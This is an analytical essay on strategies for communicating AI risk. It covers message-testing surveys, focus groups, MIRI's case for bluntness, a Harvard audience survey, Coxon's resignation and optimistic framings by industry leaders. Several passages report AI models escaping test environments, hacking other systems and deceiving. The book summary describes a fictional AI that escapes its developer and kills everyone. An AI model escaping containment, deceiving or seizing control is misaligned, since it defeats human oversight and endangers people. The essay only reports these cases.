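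This method is called MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. Its main advantage is that it forces people to choose, whereas many respondents asked to rate messages from one to ten will give almost everything an eight. It also gives researchers a lot of information per question. Suppose someone sees messages A, B, C and D, and picks A as the most compelling and D as the least. Then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D, which settles five of the six comparisons, all except B against C. Each respondent in the survey saw 15 sets of four messages, or 60 in total, so each of the 18 messages came up a little more than three times on average.

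The simplest way to score the answers is to subtract the number of times people picked a message as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, and to divide by the number of times it appeared. Here is an invented example in which 100 people see the same four messages once:

| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | (40 − 10) / 100 = +0.30 |
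| Children | 35 | 5 | (35 − 5) / 100 = +0.30 |
| Inequality | 15 | 35 | (15 − 35) / 100 = −0.20 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | (10 − 50) / 100 = −0.40 |

The messages about jobs and children tie, but the jobs message drew more support and more criticism. The extinction message comes last, although ten people found it the most compelling.

In the real survey, messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied least, so the exact wording seemed to matter less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk had the lowest average. In their abstract, the researchers call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged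 18 to 24.

A ranking like this only compares the messages with each other. The scores always add up to zero, because every choice of a best message comes with a choice of a worst one. The table would look the same if all four messages became twice as persuasive, or if none of them persuaded anybody, so a theme's rank doesn't show whether it works. Respondents also only predicted which message would be most likely to make them act. They didn't report whether they believed the messages, and nobody checked whether they later signed or wrote anything.

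Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could change its average a lot. One mental health message described an AI that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. That message did so badly that the theme would have averaged about zero without it. Better writing might also have improved the result for existential risk, though the researchers think the choice of theme matters more than the style.

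A ranking also depends on which themes the researchers include. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder who argues for opening with present harms, describes a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. The researchers measured how willing people were to act after reading about various harms from AI. Environmental harm, which was not among the six American themes, came first with 100 points on the trial's index. Jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. So extinction did badly in both countries, but jobs were well behind the leader in Britain. Social Change Lab also has a practical interest in the answer, as the title of its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, suggests.

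Above all, the American survey did not test the strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, which is to begin with jobs or children and then move on to larger risks. Their respondents only compared single messages. Someone who finds a message about jobs compelling may be no more willing to hear about extinction afterwards.

### A script that runs from jobs to catastrophe

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 came closer to testing that strategy, because the participants heard the whole argument. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and mid-August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences gain or lose their support.

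Engagious, an American consultancy that tests and refines messages, expected that a script would have to earn credibility with present concerns before it could raise catastrophic risks and then call for regulation. The version it ended up recommending has four parts:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with a recent incident as the example.
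3. Future problems: people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using AI to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Government action, such as testing AI systems for risks, making companies report incidents, and requiring a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

The July script lacked the second part. It instead moved from present to future problems by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't explain the difference, and both groups had the same reason to be suspicious of executives who keep selling products they warn could be catastrophic.

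For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the incident had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people who would have dismissed the future problems as scaremongering now found them plausible. The firm had planned to begin with present concerns, but had not foreseen that it would also need a real example to connect them to the future. The Center for AI Safety had already advised speakers to use real incidents.

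The groups also showed that the wording of the first worry matters a lot. In July the script claimed that AI is making people dumber. This did poorly because participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, although they did worry about children. In August Engagious replaced it with a claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better, especially with liberals. A speaker who opens with a present harm can easily insult listeners by mistake.

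Focus groups are good for finding out why a sentence fails, but not for measuring how many people a script would persuade, because they are small and the members hear one another's reactions. Engagious gives no group sizes or dial scores, so it's unclear what "sizable" means. The incident also wasn't the only change between July and August. The script had the new line about dehumanization and openly acknowledged that the subject sounds like science fiction. Engagious doesn't describe any group that heard the future problems first, which would show whether the order matters.

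It also names no sponsor. Engagious helps clients with business and advocacy messages, according to its *Swing Voter Project* page, so a client may well have paid for these tests. If so, that client probably favors regulation, since the recommended script is a case for regulation. Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script against it, and participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy, but a company that sells AI might have written a more convincing one.

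### Worried people who do not sign

Jobs came first in the American message test and appear first in Engagious' script. They are also the theme with the best independent evidence, but that evidence is less encouraging. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The researchers, who are academic economists and political scientists, registered their plans before collecting the data in October and November 2024.

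Before reading anything, about two-thirds of respondents already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs. The third statement combined the two. Respondents had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue, so they can't have skipped it altogether.

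Of the people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they gave their reasons. So far, the campaigners are right that talking about jobs makes people more likely to want the government to act.

The researchers also offered a choice of three petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement did not significantly change people's willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered it slightly, by 3 and 3.5 points. A speaker who presents both sides may therefore lose a few signatures, but that seems a poor reason to stop presenting both.

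About 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did. This is partly because the polling company allowed the link to Change.org only at the end, after more questions, and people then had to leave the survey and sign in public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that more than a quarter of participants in the British trial signed a real petition for AI regulation. The rate can therefore be much higher than 3%, but the gap between what people said and what they did is a reason to be careful with any test that asks people what they *would* do, including the MaxDiff survey.

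The effect on opinions did not last either. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again a couple of months later and found that policy views no longer differed by which statement people had read. By then Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, so people had other things on their minds. One short text is also a weak test of a campaign that repeats its message for years.

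The extra concern about job losses came mostly from people who had been optimistic beforehand. The bookkeeper at the dinner table already worries about her job, so she will probably learn little from hearing that AI threatens jobs. Discussing it still helps her cousin, because it shows her that he takes her worry seriously, but he should not expect the subject itself to turn her into a campaigner. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly found in their focus groups that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of politics, and tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

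The experiment is a limited test of the strategy. Its statements dealt with robots as well as AI, came from a politician rather than a friend, and never went on to larger risks. Its respondents also answered in 2024, when AI was a less familiar part of working life. Still, it tests the opening on its own, which seems to increase support for government action but lead to little or no extra effort from the listener.

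### Stopping at the first worry

Listeners who do act may act only on the first worry, as Social Change Lab pointed out in an analysis published by Waging Nonviolence (2025). Campaigners have won victories over particular uses of AI, such as city bans on facial recognition, but their protests remain "disparate and localized" and have not grown into concern about larger risks. The climate movement did build concern about a long-term danger, partly by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts. But traffic pollution and climate change both come from burning fuel, so a measure against one often helps with the other. The present and future harms of AI are not always so closely related.

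The protests against data centers show that people can organize around an existing worry without making AI safer. According to the founder's post, more than 800 groups in 49 American states now oppose data center projects, and a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped one. The biggest protest yet by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people in London. The comparison is a little unfair, since signing a petition takes much less time than marching, but local anger is clearly easier to organize. However, the protesters want lower power bills and enough water, so they succeed if the company builds its data center in another state, even though the AI trained there is no safer.

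Trippenbach and colleagues recognize this danger. They write that a campaign could stall at shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots, which calm the public without giving governments any lasting ability to deal with AI. It could also provoke the industry into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic. They argue that campaigners must deliberately ask for remedies that cover both kinds of harm. After a chatbot contributes to a suicide, for example, campaigners can demand testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. These rules would also help against more dangerous systems.

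This approach works better for some worries than others. A law requiring companies to test chatbots before children can use them creates inspectors and test methods that a government could later use on more powerful models. The obvious remedies for lost jobs are retraining and unemployment benefits, and neither makes AI easier to control. So job loss, which scored highest in the message test, may be one of the worst concerns for a listener to stop at. Harm to children scored nearly as well and has more useful remedies, though a speaker would need to ask for testing and not just an age limit.

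There are some signs that narrow concerns can lead to broader laws. The founder's main example is Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had been shown harmful content by Instagram's algorithm. The government later extended the act to AI chatbots. In the same 2025 session, California passed a law on AI companions and the first American law aimed directly at the developers of the most advanced AI. But this doesn't show that the companion law helped the other one pass, and the founder admits that the step from narrow harms to rules for advanced AI is the least proven part of the argument.

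It may also matter less than campaigners fear if some people never come to worry about catastrophe. Participants in Engagious's July groups supported all six policies it put to them, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives were grudging and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, while some liberals in August doubted that anyone would enforce the rules. If people already support testing and kill switches because of what AI does now, a campaigner who only wants those policies has little need to persuade them that AI could kill everyone. A campaigner who wants a long halt to AI development probably does need to, because people would have to give up far more, and worry about jobs alone may not seem a good enough reason.

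Other listeners may follow the whole argument and then feel manipulated. The founder writes that "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones", meaning that people can help your cause without sharing your reasons. This is true of most political coalitions, but the bookkeeper might be upset to learn that her cousin had asked about her job because it was a strategically useful place to begin.

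The best reply is that the opening must not be a pretext. Yudkowsky's test of the whole story applies to conversations as well as articles. Nobody should feign concern about jobs, and someone who is concerned can discuss them without steering every sentence toward extinction. Mentioning the larger worry early also helps, even if the details come later. The cousin could have told her at the start, "I worry about that too, and about some bigger things, but tell me about yours first."

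## Stating the worst case plainly

The bookkeeper's cousin brought up extinction late in the conversation, and only as something that "some experts think". That was honest if he doesn't know who is right, but if he privately expects AI to kill everyone, he left out the most important thing he believes. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks people do this all the time. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, and he wants people who believe something like the title to say so.

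### The case for bluntness

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) complains mostly about people who work on AI policy. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The guests had softened their message for an official who was already more alarmed than they sounded. The official replied that their own worry was AI that improves itself, becomes superintelligent and wipes out humanity, in a process that could start within three years.

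Soares thinks listeners are good at noticing embarrassment. If a speaker seems ashamed of a belief, people tend to treat it as shameful. They also notice when a request doesn't fit the danger. A person who expects everyone to die and asks for annual safety reports seems to be hiding something. A speaker who spends a meeting with a politician on a milder worry may send the politician after the wrong problem. The speaker will also find it awkward to come back a year later and say that everyone is about to die.

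He uses "courage" to describe what someone says, not their tone. He is happy for someone to politely tell a senator that the senator doesn't have to agree, and to work with the senator on other things in the meantime. He approves of saying, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He disapproves when someone who fears superintelligence says that we can all agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. He also dislikes it when someone who thinks the risk is substantial argues that even a tiny risk deserves attention because the consequences are so large. One reader added that people hear this argument so often that they have learned to ignore it.

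Another reason MIRI is blunt is that it wants something drastic. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It wants humanity to build smarter-than-human machines someday, but only after learning how to do so safely. Politicians usually compromise, and MIRI expects compromise to weaken an ordinary safety bill until it is useless. It believes politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the alternative would kill everyone, including their own children.

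This reasoning is sound for a worldwide halt, which would be very expensive and require rival governments to accept inspections. Hardly any politician would agree to that just to prevent biased hiring software. The reasoning matters much less for the milder rules that Engagious's focus groups supported anyway.

MIRI also noticed that many other organizations were already taking the diplomatic approach, though some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. So MIRI saw an opening for a group that stated its full views publicly. It accepted that some people would dismiss it or stop inviting it, at least for a while.

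People who state the worst case plainly can point to others who have done the same. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped lay the foundations of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is plain about the danger but includes no specific demands, which is presumably why people building the technology could sign it.

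### The book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much more specific. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) describes its three parts. The first explains why a superintelligent AI would probably want something other than what its makers intended. Evolution in effect trained humans to have as many descendants as possible, but humans invented contraception. Similarly, a company might train an AI to keep users chatting and end up with one that prefers artificial chat partners and has no use for real people. The second part is a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and eventually kills everyone. The third proposes a treaty to ban further progress in AI. Governments would inspect any large collection of AI chips, forbid research into training AI more cheaply, and as a last resort bomb illegal data centers, even if the country that owned them threatened nuclear war.

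MIRI told its donors that the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. So the title did not scare off every buyer, but we can't tell from the ranking how many buyers were new to the subject. Yudkowsky already had a large following, and Soares had asked readers of his post on courage to order early, because early orders help a book onto the list.

Alexander, a blogger who has followed the subject for years, thinks AI is less than 25% likely to cause a catastrophe, and prefers modest steps such as making AI companies more open about what they do. He reports that MIRI considers such steps about as useful as wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. Both sides insist that they say what they believe and would not change their message for publicity, but each also thinks its own message is better publicity. Alexander finds this a funny coincidence, and it is a reason to distrust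 both sides' judgment about what persuades people.

He liked the book, but two of his complaints concern its manner. The story of Sable has so many dramatic twists, including hacked cryptocurrency and people who think Sable is their AI boyfriend, that readers have many chances to decide it all sounds crazy. He also objected that Yudkowsky and Soares made the section on military strikes impossible to miss, when they could have said that they would follow the usual practice in arms control and moved on. Critics love to quote that section, so even writers who hide nothing have to choose what to emphasize.

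### Speakers who are less certain

Alexander could not honestly tell people that everyone will die, and many people who worry about AI are in his position. In a discussion below Soares's post, a reader who disagreed with Soares on many other things suggested that these people find a claim they are sure of, such as that the risk is real and society should do more about it, and say it without embarrassment.

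Soares advised people to present their concerns as obvious and sensible. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought this was a mistake when the listener doesn't find the concerns obvious. The listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're an idiot, and won't feel free to ask why anyone would believe such a thing. Shlegeris prefers to state his concerns plainly while saying which ones are easier to accept. For example, he treats "AI is a huge deal" as easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff".

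Soares mostly agreed. He had in mind experts who argue so much about whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they forget they would call the race to superintelligence reckless at either figure. When a politician asks how bad things are, these experts explain their doubts about the number, and the politician leaves thinking nobody is sure there is a problem.

But people at 25% may disagree with Soares about more than the number. One of them replied that he couldn't honestly announce that the race "should stop", because some ways of stopping it would make things worse. He loosely compared this to leftists in Iran who confidently said that the Shah's regime should end. They had a point, but what came next mattered enormously. A person can therefore be plain about the danger but not the remedy, and MIRI's strategy needs people to be plain about both.

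### Endorsements and a vetoed bill

Soares's evidence that bluntness works came mainly from advance readers of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they reached through distant connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, were also surprisingly willing to endorse it.

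Soares acknowledges how selective this evidence is. Few of the celebrities he cold-emailed replied, and most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none of them would do so in public, so their support is not yet much use to MIRI.

His other example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the people drafting it to say outright that AI threatened human extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. They did not, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it was slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it was too timid, because opponents attacked it as ordinary regulation that would hold back a growing industry. He admits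 that each of them took the veto as support for what they already thought.

A commenter asked which opponents of the bill would have supported a stronger version. Soares replied that he had no firm opinion on whether a blunter bill would have passed. As far as he could remember, he had told the authors it would be less likely to pass but better for the public debate. This is much more modest than claiming that bluntness wins, and a legislator with one bill to pass might reasonably ignore it.

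### A survey at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a talk about the book in a public lecture series at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for another 13 from the audience. Kestin raised objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. For instance, he asked whether today's AI models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing.

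Attendees answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. For the main question, they estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that nobody outside the AI companies does much to stop them. They also said how confident they were in that estimate, whether they agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, and what they did for a living. After the event, they also said how much they had known about the subject before that day.

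About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match 89 who did both. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, 13 were retired, and about half worked outside academia, so they were not typical of a Harvard class.

The median estimate (the middle answer when all are ranked from lowest to highest) rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer, while 29 went up and six went down. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement with the extinction statement began at 93%, so it had little room to rise, and ended at 96%, but the share who *strongly* agreed went from 73% to 85%.

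| Knew about the subject beforehand | People | Went up | No change | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| All 89 | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The last row includes one person who had known nothing at all. Newcomers' answers changed most, and none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of Kestin's objections, but only two experts changed their answers, far too few to support an explanation. People who already know an argument are also unlikely to react much to hearing it again.

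People rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, which is one weakness of the table. Someone who found the talk eye-opening might decide afterwards that they had known very little. This would put some of the people whose views changed most into the top row, whatever their actual knowledge had been.

The averages also need some care, because nobody gave an exact probability. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint:

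| Answer | Counted as |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | 30% |
| 40–60% | 50% |
| 60–80% | 70% |
| 80–95% | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | 97.5% |

An attendee who goes from 39% to 41% crosses a boundary between ranges, so the change counts as 20 points (from 30% to 50%), while a much larger change from 41% to 59% counts as zero. At either end of the scale, moving up one range adds only 10 points. Such errors partly cancel out over 89 people, but the true average change could have been somewhat larger or smaller than six points.

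The method distorts the median more. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer in order, and it can only take one of the seven midpoints. If the 45th answer moves from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, the median jumps 20 points, and in principle one person changing their answer can cause this. "From 50% to 70%" is therefore correct but makes the event sound more persuasive than it was, and the six-point rise in the mean is a better guide.

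Chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise. Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it. Kestin and Soares calculate that this result is 3,734 times more likely if each change had a 29 in 35 chance of being an increase than if increases and decreases were equally likely. They chose 29 in 35 to fit the result, which makes the ratio as large as possible, but the result would still be very rare if increases and decreases were equally likely.

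However, social pressure may explain some of the rise. These people had just spent an hour with a likable, or at least famous, expert when they saw the same question again, and some may have answered as they thought a good listener should. Anonymity reduces this problem but does not remove it, and there was no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a talk on something else. Forty people who answered the first survey never answered the second. If people unimpressed by the talk were more likely to skip it, the measured rise is too large.

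The audience was also unusual from the start, since people who attend an evening talk about human extinction are probably interested in the possibility. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question, though it didn't assume that nobody would restrain the companies. Before Soares spoke, 93% of this audience agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

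Soares spoke at the event and co-wrote both the book and the study, and Kestin moderated the event he was studying. They list most of these limitations themselves. Still, both had reasons to hope the event had gone well, and they might not have written up a survey in which nobody's views changed.

None of the 15 people who knew only a little lowered their estimate, which counts against the fear that a blunt message drives newcomers away. But nobody gave a similar audience a softer talk, so the survey can't show that bluntness persuaded people better than tact would have. The missing comparison matters because extinction came last on average in the American message test, where people could compare it with other worries.

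### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Six months later, a blunt warning reached a huge audience that had not bought a book or gone to a lecture. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

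Coxon's post had 142 million views within two days, according to *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican whom Soares had quoted in 2025 as an opponent of regulation, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

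Other insiders had given similar warnings with much less effect, so this may not be the triumph for Soares's advice that it appears to be. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares several of them. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that "shiny products" had taken priority over safety, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic in February 2026, and drew about one million. A defender of bluntness could reply that, unlike Coxon, neither of them said AI might kill everyone. But Hinton had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20% after leaving Google in 2023, and Congress did not react like this.

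Any of several other factors may have mattered more than Coxon's wording. Much had changed by September 2026. Most Americans had turned against new data centers earlier that year. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the government to support tools for slowing AI down. Colleagues still working at Anthropic confirmed what Coxon said, and he had left two months before his shares in the company would have become his, which made it harder to dismiss his post as advertising, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

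Luck may have mattered too. Lichtenberg points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more people repeat it. A post can start one because the right accounts happened to share it early. Cascades spread both true and false claims, and view counts include people who opened a post to laugh at it, so 142 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or that people agreed with him.

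The episode shows that a plain warning of extinction can now get a serious hearing from politicians in both parties. Fear of sounding crazy is a weaker excuse for avoiding the subject than it was in 2023. But this is one success among several similar attempts, and any lessons drawn from it have to account for the ones that failed.

Some commentators thought Coxon and his colleagues should never have talked like this. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called it "ridiculous and irresponsible". He didn't doubt their sincerity, but thought they were zealots from a small, closed community who frightened millions of people too busy with jobs and families to check the details. He listed earlier alarms, including researchers' fear in 2019 that GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release. He also argued that making bioweapons or launching nuclear missiles is far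 harder than such warnings imply, and that people would have ways to fight back.

Soares's case for courage is no answer to this criticism, because a person can sincerely and bravely say something false. The only answer is to give reasons, and Coxon gave none in his most famous sentence beyond the fact that insiders believe it. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but feared that competition would make it do so. That worry is reasonable, but milder than his posts.

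Hubinger's reply caused a different kind of anger. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, found the reply more shocking than the resignation, since former employees had made such claims before. A warning from someone who stays at the company sounded like a threat to him. Soares would probably give Hubinger credit for candor. One of Soares's examples of a courageous statement comes from an imaginary AI developer who says that nobody should be racing toward superintelligence, but that he is doing it anyway because he would do it better than the next person.

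An AI reporter at Fortune complained that Coxon's post was another that left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Coxon did ask other AI researchers to consider whether to continue their work, but that doesn't help people outside the field decide what to do.

Polls can't show how far the episode changed people's minds. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of Americans had already told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In a poll that Common Dreams reported a week after Coxon's resignation, 63% feared that AI could end humanity. By the end of September, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These figures don't establish a rising trend, because thinking that something is likely, fearing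 that it could happen and being concerned about it are different responses. The Quinnipiac respondents were also much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), another poll from that September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is less encouraging for MIRI. MIRI could say that the public has not yet understood the danger, while Alexander's moderates could say that people understood the warning and chose the moderate answer.

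## Reassuring people and describing a good future

People who run AI companies tend to read such polls differently, as a sign that the public has heard plenty about danger and hardly anything about what AI is for. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in August 2026 that AI builders had "not as a field done a very good job" of explaining the benefits or how to limit the harm, though they had talked about extinction and lost jobs for years (Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026)). If he is right, frightened listeners need someone to speak calmly and describe a future they can picture.

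Speakers can try to calm people by describing the change as gradual, by promising specific benefits such as cures, or by keeping quiet about the dangers. The first two approaches conflict more than speakers seem to notice.

### Making the change sound gradual

For decades, Kurzweil has made the Singularity sound gradual. He expects AI to match people at everything by 2029, and people to merge with it and become a billion times more intelligent by 2045. Adam Becker's critical chapter on him, *Machines of Loving Grace*, recounts how he makes this sound ordinary. Kurzweil points out that people already keep phones in their pockets and watches on their wrists, and that some have pacemakers in their hearts. He presents joining brains to machines as just the next step in a trend that began with the wheel, the lever and fire.

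This is calming because the listener never has to imagine a day when everything changes. But Kurzweil also says the 21st century will bring 20,000 years of progress instead of 100, and he hopes to re-create his dead father using DNA that tiny robots will collect from around the grave. A listener who was happy to hear about pacemakers may then lose confidence.

Altman took a similar approach in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025. It opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and adds that so far this has been much less weird than it should be. Altman predicted that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He also argued that people quickly get used to each wonder, so someone amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wants to know when it will write a novel. He described exponential progress as "one smooth curve"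 that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

The mathematics is right. Suppose an ability doubles every year and is at 1 today. Three years ago it was at ⅛, so it has gained ⅞ since then. In three years it will be at 8, a gain of 7. The next three years therefore bring eight times as much change as the last three, and the ratio is the same whichever year you start from.

But a smooth curve can still rise too fast for people to keep up. Altman suggests that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a month, which is 120 times today's pace. Passing a law or training for a new job could still take about as long as it does now. His metaphor is also odd, because Vinge's Event Horizon is the point beyond which nobody can predict anything. Altman says we have passed it, then predicts that people will still swim in lakes.

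He has a point about how quickly people adapt, since chatbots went from astonishing to ordinary within a few years. But public concern about AI has hardly changed in Pew's polls since 2023, even as AI became part of daily life.

Ars Technica complained in *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) that Altman seemed to be arguing that AI is all upside. This is a little unfair, since he wrote that whole classes of jobs would go away and that developers must make superintelligence safe before making it cheap and widely available. Zvi Mowshowitz had a better objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He said the post tried to convince people that everything would be fine when "very clearly the default" was that it would not. This dispute is about the forecast, so whether Altman's tone is suitable depends on who is right about the danger, not on his choice of words.

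### Promising cures

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of what AI might do for people. He first explains why he had mostly avoided the subject. He thought market forces would probably deliver many of the benefits anyway, while work on the risks could change the outcome. He also thought that company leaders who praise AI can sound like propagandists or prophets, and that talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes the benefits seem unreal. He wrote the essay because he thought people also needed something to hope for: "Fear is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough".

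Amodei's central prediction is that millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner could make major discoveries in biology ten times as often as people do now. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the natural bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone realized they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent holds biology back. He doubts that AI could make such discoveries a hundred times as often, because cells grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

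Working ten times faster, biologists would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". He thinks this progress could prevent Alzheimer's and nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

An advantage of concrete promises is that people can check them. Amodei notes that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year. If that continues for a century, the share of today's rate that remains is

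0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

This is a fall of 87%, so a century of ordinary progress would eliminate most cancer deaths. But he thinks a fall of 95% or more is possible, which would take about 148 years at the present rate. He must therefore expect AI to do somewhat better than speed up the existing trend. He mentions drugs that stop cancer at its earliest stage and treatments adapted to each cancer's genome.

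Amodei also assumed that everything goes right, started the five to ten years only once such an AI exists, and expected many details to be wrong. People who repeat the idea usually leave out these caveats and say that AI will cure cancer. By August 2026, Amodei himself had given up on that line. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that it was now more of a cliché than an inspiration and that most people found it deceptive. He added that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer."

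### Executives and a hostile public

The investor Gavin Baker had blamed Amodei's warnings for the American backlash against AI, especially against data centers. According to Dmytro Syzov's report for InternetUA (2026), Baker wanted Amodei to be a more positive advocate for his industry. Amodei replied that he had written about as much on benefits as on risks, and that the real problem was that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, and always suspect a new trick. He thought it fair to say that AI companies, including his own, had not yet kept their big promises.

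An OpenAI employee doubted that keeping them would be enough. As Constantin reports, she pointed out that drug companies constantly produce advances but are still among the least trusted businesses. People also judge a company by its prices, its lobbying and how much power it ends up with. A patient can be grateful for a cure and still resent the company that sells it, which is a serious problem for Amodei's plan.

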